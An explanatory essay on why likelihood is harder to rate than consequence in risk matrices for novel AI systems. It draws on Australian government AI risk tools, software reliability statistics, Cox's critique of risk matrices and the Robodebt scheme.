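# Why likelihood is harder to assess than consequence in risk matrices for novel AI systems

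## What a risk matrix asks on each axis

A risk matrix is a table for sorting risks by how much attention they need. One axis is likelihood, which is how probable or frequent a harmful event is. The other is consequence, which is how bad the harm would be if the event happened. Many standards call this second axis severity. An assessor picks a band on each axis, and the cell where the bands meet gives a rating such as low, medium or high. Armed forces, aviation, factories and cybersecurity teams have used these tables for decades, and governments now use them for artificial intelligence.

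*Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, says each axis usually has three to eight bands. The bands may be words ("remote", "catastrophic") or numbers, such as a chance between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 per year at one site. Where both axes use numbers, neighbouring bands typically differ by a factor of ten, so two risks in the same cell can differ a hundredfold. The Ministry therefore treats the matrix as a coarse tool, good for ranking problems within one system but poor at measuring absolute risk.

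A risk matrix asks how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. The harms a new AI system could cause have often happened before through other causes, such as a tired official, an older program or a burst pipe, so people can study how much damage they did. But nobody has used the new system yet, so there is no record of how often it causes them. Likelihood is therefore said to be the harder axis to fill in.

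### The Australian matrix for AI

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees how other federal agencies use technology, published a five-by-five risk matrix with its first policy on AI in government, which took effect on 1 September 2024. The cells below come from the agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*.

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
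| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Almost certain | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |

In the "severe" column, the four cells from "unlikely" to "almost certain" are rated high, and the "rare" cell is rated medium. So once an assessor has settled on "severe", the rating depends only on whether they judge the event to be "rare" or something more likely.

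In its *Risk consequence rating advice*, the Digital Transformation Agency attached percentages to the five likelihood bands for a trial of its assessment tool in late 2024. "Rare" meant less than 5%, "unlikely" 5–30%, "possible" 31–60%, "likely" 61–90% and "almost certain" 91% or more. On that scale, the rating in the severe column changes at 5%. An assessor who estimates 6% when the true likelihood is 90% therefore still gets the right rating, while one who estimates 4% when it is 6% gets the wrong one. The boundary is also at the low end of the scale, where there are the fewest harmful events to count.

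Version 2.0 replaced the first policy on 15 December 2025 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). It came with a new impact assessment tool that has its own likelihood table and matrix, so the cells above come from the 2024 policy. The basic procedure is the same, in that agencies choose a likelihood and a consequence and then read off a rating of low, medium or high. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's introduction to the tool, agencies have until 15 December 2026 to put the assessment in place for the AI uses that the policy covers.

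An agency can end the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* after four of its twelve sections if every risk is rated low, but must complete all twelve if any risk is rated medium or high. For a medium rating, the agency need only consider putting the system under a designated board or a senior executive. For a high rating, that oversight is compulsory. The Australian Computer Society's summary for members (ACS, 2025) adds that the agency must then also review the system every year and report the remaining risks to the Digital Transformation Agency.

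### A system that flags overpayments

Suppose a welfare agency wants an AI system that compares benefit payments with wage records and flags people who may have been overpaid. Staff would then use the flags to decide whom to pursue for repayment. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), the current policy covers such a system on at least two grounds, because it materially influences administrative decisions and uses personal data. The harm to rate is a wrongful debt, a demand for money that the person never owed.

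For consequence, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* describes each band in words. For harm to individuals, "minor" means isolated incidents that mildly affect the public, "major" means significant harm with distress and possibly lasting damage, and "severe" means profound harm across broad segments of the public. The welfare agency can learn much of what it needs to choose a band before it switches the system on, because officials and older software also make mistakes. People who received mistaken demands from them can describe what followed, such as the savings they spent and the months an appeal took.

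However, "isolated" and "broad segments" describe how many people the harm reaches, which depends on how often the system errs. One wrongful debt might be minor or moderate, but ten thousand from the same fault could be severe. The consequence band therefore already partly reflects frequency, and the agency has to define the event it is rating before it can fill in either axis.

The choice of event can also make the risk look lower than it is. The UK Ministry of Defence warns of "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides one safety issue into several accidents, each of which appears less risky. In the welfare case, an assessor could replace "wrongful debts" with three entries, for students, casual workers and carers. Each entry is less likely than the whole and might fall into a lower likelihood band, even though the system has not changed.

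### What likelihood needs

A rate is the number of events divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they were counted, measured in units such as decisions, hours, miles or payments checked. A track record is the count of harmful events together with that exposure. Forty complaints about wrongful debts are not a track record without the number of payments checked, because forty in a thousand checks is a much higher rate than forty in ten million.

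Before launch the exposure is zero, so the agency has to use a record from elsewhere. Its reference class is the set of past cases that it treats as similar enough to supply a rate. These could come from human officers doing the same job, the rule-based program that the AI system would replace, a bank's fraud detector from the same supplier, or flagging systems in other welfare agencies. These candidates may well have different error rates, and the agency cannot determine which of them the new system resembles just by reading the records carefully. A novel AI system here means one whose design, abilities or setting differ so much from those of earlier systems that their failure rates cannot simply carry over.

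Standard practice relies on comparison with similar systems throughout. The UK Ministry of Defence gives three examples of possible sources for a matrix's estimates: the judgement of experts who know similar systems, historical data from the same or similar systems, and detailed modelling. Modelling breaks an accident into steps, so it still needs a probability for each step.

A likelihood figure also mixes two kinds of uncertainty that are worth separating. The first is variation in the world, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. If a system wrongly flags one person in a thousand, who is flagged and when is a matter of chance, and further study of the system's overall error rate will not remove that chance. The second is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. The agency may not know whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in fifty, but evidence can reduce this uncertainty.

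Some invented numbers show how the two get tangled. An assessor is 90% confident that the flagging system is sound, in which case the chance of wrongful debts on a severe scale within a year is 1%. The remaining 10% goes to a hidden fault in the data, in which case the chance is 50%. The overall probability is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

On the 2024 scale, a 5.9% chance is "unlikely", which combined with "severe" gives a rating of high. But the assessor believes the system is either sound, and should be rated medium, or faulty, and should be rated high. Neither case has a 5.9% chance of disaster, and nearly all of that figure comes from not knowing which case is true. A single mark in a cell hides this uncertainty. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars on the matrix for uncertain estimates. Here the bar would run from "rare" into "possible", crossing the boundary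 between medium and high.

Australia's current tool handles uncertainty more bluntly. In its *Inherent risk assessment*, the Digital Transformation Agency tells assessors to choose the higher rating where there is uncertainty or disagreement, and to use the highest rating in any category as the rating for the whole system. This is sensible for a cautious government, but a reader who sees only a "high" rating cannot tell whether it reflects a well-founded estimate or ignorance.

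### Likelihood per what?

The 2024 percentages also lack a unit. The only period attached to them is "the foreseeable future", with no amount of use given. A 5% chance per payment is very different from a 5% chance per year or over the system's lifetime.

Widely used software can cause harm often even when harm is very unlikely in any one interaction. At ten million interactions a day, a rate of one harm per million interactions comes to ten harms a day, or 3,650 a year.

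This point alone can move the welfare example across the whole matrix. Suppose the system checks two million payments a year, each check has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a wrongful debt, and the agency rates a wrongful debt as "moderate". If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful debt in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance per check.

| Period | Checks | Average number of wrongful debts | Chance of at least one | Band on the 2024 scale | Rating if "moderate" |
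| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% | Rare | Low |
| One day | about 5,480 | 0.05 | 5.3% | Unlikely | Medium |
| Thirty days | about 164,000 | 1.6 | 81% | Likely | Medium |
| One year | 2,000,000 | 20 | over 99.99% | Almost certain | High |

The system is the same in every row. Two honest assessors given the same error rate could both follow the instructions and still report different ratings, one low and one high.

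It is also generous to assume that errors are independent. A program repeats the same mistake on every case that fits the pattern, whereas a tired official's mistakes are scattered. If the flagging system mishandles irregular pay, it may wrongly flag every casual worker on the books in the same week. Suppose one system produces about twenty scattered wrongful debts every year, while another usually produces none but, one year in a hundred, produces two thousand at once. Both average twenty a year. The first is "almost certain" and "moderate", which the matrix rates high. The second, whose pattern of failure is more typical of software, is rated only medium, even if the agency calls two thousand simultaneous wrongful debts "severe", because a 1% chance in any given year counts as "rare".

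Engineers know about the unit problem, so the UK Ministry of Defence's numerical example uses the unit "per year on one site". The Ministry also cautions that using one matrix for different systems does not make their ratings comparable, because the number of people exposed and the rate of use may differ. For example, a chatbot for the whole public and a tool for six analysts might fall in the same cell despite having little else in common.

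Likelihood estimates also depend on which safeguards are counted. For the 2024 trial, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment* had agencies rate each risk after allowing for planned mitigations. The current tool starts from inherent risk, meaning the risk under existing baseline controls but before any new ones. If the welfare agency plans to have an officer check every flag by hand, only the first method counts that check. The two likelihoods could be far apart, and again each would be correct under its own method.

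### Leveson's claim

The best-known statement of the asymmetry comes from outside AI. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson acknowledges some problems in defining severity but says that "the biggest problems arise in trying to assess likelihood", which she calls impossible to predict with any accuracy. STPA (systems theoretic process analysis) is a method she favours for finding the ways a system can become dangerous.

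She has in mind the matrix in the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, whose top-severity column is much like the Australian one. A catastrophic event is rated high in the three most probable bands, serious at "remote" and medium at "improbable". There too, the rating of the worst events depends on distinguishing one low likelihood from another.

Leveson's main reason is that assessors may define likelihood from past events, but most systems today differ a great deal from their predecessors, with far more software and newer designs. These differences are usually intended, because people build a new system when the old one no longer suits them. Even when a design stays the same, the likelihood changes because people change how and where they use it, and she holds that systems drift toward higher risk over time. The big decisions about where to focus safety effort also come early in development,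 when there is hardly any detailed design from which to work out a probability.

She adds that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of a way for it to happen, and may call it impossible when they can't think of one. They also tend to stop looking once they have found one cause. Both habits push assessors toward the least likely bands of the matrix, which are the bands that determine the ratings of severe events.

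Leveson was writing about software-intensive systems, and her examples are a military helicopter and a naval vessel. People now make the same claim about AI, and on its face her argument applies well. An AI model may be newer relative to its predecessors than a helicopter is, and its users can put it to new purposes without anyone changing the design. Even when its risks are estimated well, AI lacks the standards for acceptable risk that older fields have. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) define risk in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. They point out that an engineer in a mature field may be able to look up in a standard how much risk is acceptable, but they see no such shortcut for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a broad range of tasks.

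Leveson claims both that nobody can predict likelihood with any accuracy and that likelihood is harder to assess than severity. The first claim is absolute, so a single well-calibrated forecast would count against it. The second is a comparison, which can hold even if both axes are bad or both are tolerable. The comparison is the one that matters for how to use a matrix, and Leveson's case for it is less complete than her case against likelihood. She knew of no scientific evaluation of the matrix's accuracy, and she describes her own evidence as anecdotal. She also concedes that severity can be hard to rate. When consequences are uncertain, nobody can sort them into bands objectively, because assuming the worst case makes every event severe, while assuming the expected case may make the rating too optimistic. In some systems, she notes, likelihood and severity are so entangled through the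 surrounding environment that an assessor cannot rate them separately. The welfare system has a version of this problem, since the same hidden fault would determine both how often it raises wrongful debts and how many people receive one.

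## How much failure-free use a likelihood rating needs

Likelihood is hard to assess partly because even a perfect trial leaves the failure rate uncertain. If an agency tries a new system *n* times and nothing goes wrong, the result is still compatible with a range of failure rates, and that range narrows slowly as *n* grows.

### The bound from a clean record

Call the chance of failure in one use *p*. Assume that *p* never changes and that the uses are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. One use goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* uses in a row all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

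*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the upper bound at 95% confidence. For large *n* it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free use needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 uses | about 300 uses |
| 1 in 10,000 uses | about 30,000 uses |
| 1 in 1,000,000 uses | about 3 million uses |
| 1 in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

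The table assumes no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so an agency that wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then need about 47,000 uses in total. "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free record of this length would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The probability that the true rate lies below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand.

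A welfare agency could reach the top row of the table in a day or two by running 300 test cases through its overpayment system. Likelihood is therefore hard to establish only when it has to be very low, as it does for a system that makes two million checks a year. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car must cover to show that it is safe.

The 3/*n* rule also shows how demanding the Australian matrix of 2024 was. If its 5% boundary for severe harms meant 5% per year, an agency would need 59 years without a severe harm to show at 95% confidence that such a harm belongs in the "rare" row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. One such year at each of 59 agencies would also be enough, if their systems were alike and their failures independent.

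### Two papers from 1993

Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it looks. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone can show that a piece of software meets the requirement.

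The other paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, is by Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center. It starts from the fact that software does not wear out. A program is either right or wrong for any given input. Its failures look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably, which is why the formula above applies to software.

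They then calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in ten billion hours, so engineers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would still be 114 years. One failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

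Predicting reliability from debugging data can also require impractically long running times. Engineers using this method record how fast a program improves as they remove bugs, fit a curve, and extrapolate to the reliability they need. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing six bugs had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. The fitted curve implied that reaching the reliability needed for a flight-control system would mean removing 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running time (the match with the table above is a coincidence). Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

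Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Returns diminish because testers find and remove the frequent faults early, leaving faults that rarely appear. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only if the repaired program runs for a long time.

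These results apply most strongly to fast systems with extreme targets. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testers can't easily test it faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. The welfare system is much closer to this second case, because its agency could replay a year of payments over a weekend.

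However, someone also has to decide whether each answer was right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but thought this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. For the welfare system, the oracle would have to determine whether each person was overpaid. That may take an officer an hour with the payslips, so checking 30,000 cases would take about 30,000 hours, or 15 to 20 years for one officer.

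Littlewood and Strigini also complained that other writers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, below which nobody could make a credible claim. The limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it, and how much they will pay for testing. Littlewood and Strigini had already said in 1993 that accurate predictions were often possible for moderate failure rates in stable software, so Leveson's statement that nobody can predict likelihood with any accuracy is too broad if it covers those cases.

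### What the assessor believed beforehand

An assessor filling in a risk matrix needs a single estimate of the failure rate, but the 3/*n* bound only rules out rates that are too high to fit the record. The assessor can get an estimate with the Bayesian approach, which combines the record with a prior, a belief about the failure rate held before seeing any results. When the record contains few or no failures, the prior can affect the estimate more than the record does.

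Assessors often express such a belief as a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures and *b* clean uses, and its average failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *n* more clean uses, the belief becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). Under Beta(1, 1), every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, while Beta(0.01, 1) puts most of its weight on rates very close to zero.

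Suppose one assessor holds each belief, and both watch the same 300 clean runs.

| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.01, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failure rate before the runs | 1 in 2 | 1 in 101 |
| Average failure rate after the runs | 1 in 302 | about 1 in 30,000 |
| Belief that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, before the runs | 0.01% | 91% |
| Same belief, after the runs | 3% | 97% |
| Chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 uses | 77% | 1.5% |

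The two assessors' estimates differ by a factor of 100, although both did the arithmetic correctly. The second assessor was already 91% sure that the system was very reliable before it had run, and the test added six percentage points. On the 2024 Australian scale, the first assessor would call a failure in the next 1,000 uses "likely" and the second would call it "rare". If the failure were severe, the first would rate the system's risk as high and the second would rate it as medium.

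Littlewood and Strigini did the same exercise with running time. If an assessor starts with almost no opinion, a program that has run for *t* hours without failure has an even chance of running for another *t* hours. They then asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor had to start with a 45.8% belief that it would last that long, so the test raised the probability by only about four percentage points.

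A strong prior can be reasonable if evidence supports it, such as the developer's history, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this evidence is usually thin as well. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, so the next product has about an 8% chance of missing its target. Even this figure assumes that the ten earlier products met very strict targets, which testing could not establish.

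### When a long record does not count

The calculations so far assume that the failure rate stays constant and that each use is an independent trial. AI systems can violate both assumptions, which makes a long failure-free record weaker evidence of a low failure rate.

The system itself may change. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that standard calculations of the time between failures are not enough for modern AI, because fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and new releases keep changing how a system makes decisions. If the supplier of the welfare system issues a new version every three months, each version handles 500,000 checks. If a version completes them all without a failure, the bound is 6 per million, compared with 1.5 per million for a full year of one version. Ignoring the earlier versions altogether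 would be too strict, since an update may change very little. But to count them, the agency needs to know how similar the versions are, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software.

The use may change while the software stays the same. A program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If the welfare agency has run its system on people with regular salaries and then extends it to the self-employed, its failure-free record comes from a different task.

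Hostile users are a harder case because they choose their inputs. A million honest claimants may never enter the combination of details that makes the system fail, but a fraudster needs to find it only once and can then use it repeatedly or sell it. The failure rate could then rise within a week from almost zero to whatever the fraudsters choose, with no sign of this in the earlier record. Butler and Finelli observed that a failure rate that varies over time needs even more testing than a constant one, since testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time. They were thinking of the stages of a flight, which are more predictable than fraud because they follow a schedule.

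Finally, many copies may fail together, as even separately written versions of a program have done. Engineers had hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail on the same run only about once in a trillion. Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected independence at 99% confidence. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder, so different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong.

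Such shared failures are easy to miss. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together about once in ten million. Engineers could test the system for a century and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would estimate a system failure rate about 300 times lower than the real one.

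Copies of one AI model are even less independent, since they are the same program. A thousand copies running for a year provide roughly a thousand years of experience with faults that depend on the oddities of individual cases. But if a fault depends on a shared event, such as a change in the format of wage records, all the copies encounter it on the same day, so the agency has only one year of experience with that fault.

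Suppose the welfare system completes two million checks in a year with no wrongful debts. For scattered errors, the bound is 1.5 per million checks. For a scheme-wide fault with one chance to occur that year, *n* is 1 and the bound is 1 − 0.05 = 95%, so the clean year rules out only the possibility that such a fault was almost certain to happen.

Some shared faults are easier to find than scattered ones. If the system mishandles irregular pay, it will probably go wrong on the first few casual workers in any test, and an officer who checks those cases will notice. Tests can catch faults whose triggers are already in the test data, but they are much less informative about triggers that haven't occurred yet, such as a new type of benefit, a change to a payroll company's software, or a recession in which unusually many people change jobs in the same month.

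### When a matrix ranks risks worse than chance

A risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order even when the estimates of likelihood and consequence are correct. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that if someone picks two hazards at random, a typical matrix can reliably show which is the larger risk in only a small share of cases, for example under 10%. When frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse harms tend to be rarer, a matrix can lead to worse-than-random decisions.

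Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example of a two-by-two matrix, where each axis is split into low and high and the true size of a risk is frequency multiplied by severity. A hazard that is low on both axes is rated low, and one that is high on only one axis is rated medium. Both axes run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency is assumed to be 0.75 minus its severity.

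A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is in the low band on both, so the matrix rates it low. Its true size, severity times frequency, is 0.14. Another hazard, with severity 0.65 and frequency 0.10, is rated medium, although its true size is only 0.065. All along the line through these two points, every hazard rated medium is smaller than 0.125 and every hazard rated low is at least that large. Someone who used the matrix to choose the bigger of two differently rated hazards on this line would be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

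Wide likelihood bands can cause a similar reversal. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) compares two fuel leaks under an older version of the US military standard. One leaks an ounce five times an hour, and the other leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band, so severity decides the rating, and the ten-pound leak is rated "high" while the one-ounce leak is rated "medium". But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the ten-pound leak. An AI system that makes minor errors in a huge number of cases could be underrated in the same way.

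It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the condition Cox had warned about. They expect this pattern to be common, because risk managers have already worked to make the worst harms rarer. Yet the matrix never rated an infection below one that posed a smaller risk. They found such reversals only after adding invented data points that followed the same trend. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions without determining them.

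Their matrix had tenfold bands on both axes, which probably helped. They also had good data on frequency, because blood services had measured how common the infections were. No such data exist for a new AI system, and an assessor may be unable to say whether a fault's yearly chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. With tenfold bands like those in the UK Ministry of Defence's example, that range covers four rows.

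Wider bands make the uncertainty less visible without reducing it. On the Australian scale of 2024, every value from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million counts as "rare", so the assessor can choose that rating with confidence. But two likelihoods that differ by a factor of 10,000 can then get the same rating. Cox calls this range compression. It also appeared in the blood data, where the lowest rating covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

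Cox also set out three conditions a matrix must meet to avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains them. Every risk with the top rating must be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. A gradual increase in both likelihood and consequence must not jump from the bottom rating to the top. Risks of equal size should get the same rating, at least at the two extremes. Cox proved that a matrix that meets these conditions must give its lowest rating to every cell in the bottom likelihood row and can't use its highest rating anywhere in the row above.

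The Australian matrix does neither, since it rates a "rare" and "severe" event as medium, and an "unlikely" and "severe" one as high. This may well be deliberate, because a government can decide that a disaster deserves more attention than its probability multiplied by its size would justify. Cox's conditions don't fit a matrix with that purpose.

### When structure or proof can replace trials

Engineers can be confident that a new bridge will stand without driving 3,000 test lorries over it, because they know how steel behaves, calculate the load, and build in a margin. One could object that AI assessors might do the same, and that counting failure-free runs is a needlessly slow way to learn about likelihood.

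Littlewood and Strigini accept that this works for many physical structures. It depends on identifying the stress that causes failure and on knowing that small changes in stress have small effects. Engineers can usually do neither for software, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs that may not look extreme. Modern AI adds another obstacle. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the known failure rates of its generators and transformers, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these.

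A mathematical proof could in principle do better than any number of trials, because it covers every input. Wisakanto and colleagues think the most dependable numerical assurances about advanced AI will have to be provable. Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with proofs for software. The proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. They thought better techniques could greatly reduce the first problem but would not remove the second. They noted that by 2011 the tools had improved, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

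Still, proof can support a claim that trials can't, which is that a program probably contains no relevant fault at all. Littlewood and Strigini call the chance of this the probability of perfection. If an assessor is 99% sure that a small program is perfect, the chance that it ever fails because of such a fault is at most 1%, however long it runs. A bound from testing gets weaker as use grows, because a small chance of failure per use adds up over millions of uses.

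*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design that, in its basic form, has a complicated main system to do the work and a much simpler second system to guard against its failures. The combined system fails only if the main system fails and the simple one is imperfect, so the chance of failure is at most the product of the two probabilities. Suppose tests show that the main system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the simple system contains a fault. The bound for the pair is then 1 in 100,000. Supporting the main system's figure takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, whereas supporting the pair's bound by direct testing would take about 300,000. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the assessor's doubts about the two systems are unrelated, which would not be true if, for example, both relied on the same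 mistaken specification.

Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, takes a similar middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

The welfare agency could apply the same idea by having a programmer write a short, separate program that counts debt notices and stops them after 200 in a week until a senior officer approves more. Someone could prove that this program works, because it is small and its rule is exact. Nobody can prove that the AI system always judges correctly whether a person was overpaid, because nobody can write down a complete formal definition of the right answer. If the agency is 99% sure that the counter and the approval step both work, the chance that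 a fault sends out thousands of unapproved notices in a week is at most 1%, even if the AI system is certain to go wrong at some point. That is low enough for the "rare" row without 59 years of clean use. The proof covers only the counter, so the agency would still need evidence that senior officers check each batch before they approve it.

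## How consequences are measured, and where the methods fail for AI

An assessor who has no idea how often a new AI system will fail may still know a good deal about how much harm a failure would do. Assessors rate consequence by assuming the failure has happened, so they can look up how severe similar harms have been, whatever caused them. For example, someone who receives a demand for $4,000 they don't owe has to pay it or dispute it, whether an officer, a spreadsheet or an AI model miscalculated the amount.

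*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Many drugs strain the liver, and doctors know what liver damage does to patients and what it costs. They don't know the probability that a new drug will cause this damage at a given dose.

Insurers sometimes estimate consequences without estimating likelihood. Under a US terrorism insurance programme, they have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues quote one scenario in which a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and a large amount of radioactive caesium goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta, in a light wind from the south-west. The insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' medical costs, which they could do without judging how likely the attack was.

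### One event gives a size but not a rate

The difference between the two axes is visible in a standard insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues use. If *N* harmful events happen over a period *T* and cause losses *Z*₁, *Z*₂, …, *Z*ₙ, then

estimated rate = *N* / *T*

estimated average loss = (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ) / *N*.

Only the rate depends on *T*, the exposure. An assessor can use losses from a different system in the second formula if the harm is similar. Using another system's events and exposure in the first formula makes sense only if the two systems fail about equally often, which nobody knows for a novel system.

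Suppose a group of welfare agencies has operated for a combined 20 years, and in that time one of them issued wrongful debts on a massive scale. The best estimate of the rate is once in 20 years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about once in 790 years to once in 3.6 years, and it applies only to the agencies' old systems. But the same event may have produced hundreds of thousands of demands, and researchers can find out how each one affected the person who received it.

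### Units for harm

Counting casualties is the simplest way to measure a loss, and adding up the financial losses is the most common alternative. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the US military standard whose matrix Leveson criticised, uses both, along with environmental damage.

| Band | Harm to people | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
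| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one day of work | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work | Under $100,000 |

An outcome only has to meet one criterion to fall in a band, so a death that costs no money and a $10 million loss that hurts nobody belong in the same band. The top band also has no upper limit, so an accident that kills one person gets the same rating as one that kills ten thousand.

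Economists use finer units, such as the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. In an invented example, if 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value would be $5 million, the total they would pay to prevent one death on average. This isn't the amount anyone would accept in exchange for their life. Governments use such values to decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth building.

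Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, measure illness and death on the same scale. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as less. If severe anxiety lowers a year's value to 0.8, each person who has it for a year loses 0.2 QALYs. Ten thousand such people lose 2,000 QALYs, as many as 50 people who die with 40 healthy years ahead of them. Under the military standard, by contrast, anxiety that makes nobody miss a day of work is negligible, however many people have it.

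Insurance payments and court awards have the advantage of being real payments, but insurers pay only for what the policy covers, and courts compensate only the kinds of loss that the law recognises.

### Robodebt

Australia has already had a disaster much like the one in the welfare example. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government ran an automated debt-collection scheme known as Robodebt. The system, which didn't use machine learning, spread a person's income from tax records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported to Centrelink, the welfare service.

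Averaging misstates fortnightly income for anyone with irregular pay. A casual worker might earn $13,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the $13,000 over the whole year at $500 a fortnight, so the worker appears to have hidden that amount every fortnight while on benefits.

According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in such debts against about 433,000 people. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. That averages about $4,070 demanded per person and about $1,970 recovered per person who paid.

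The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and a class action settled for $112 million in 2021. A second settlement followed after an appeal, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

| Item | Australian dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Debts wrongly asserted | at least $1,763 million |
| Part of those debts that the government recovered | about $751 million |
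| First settlement, including legal costs | $112 million |
| Compensation in the second settlement | $475 million |
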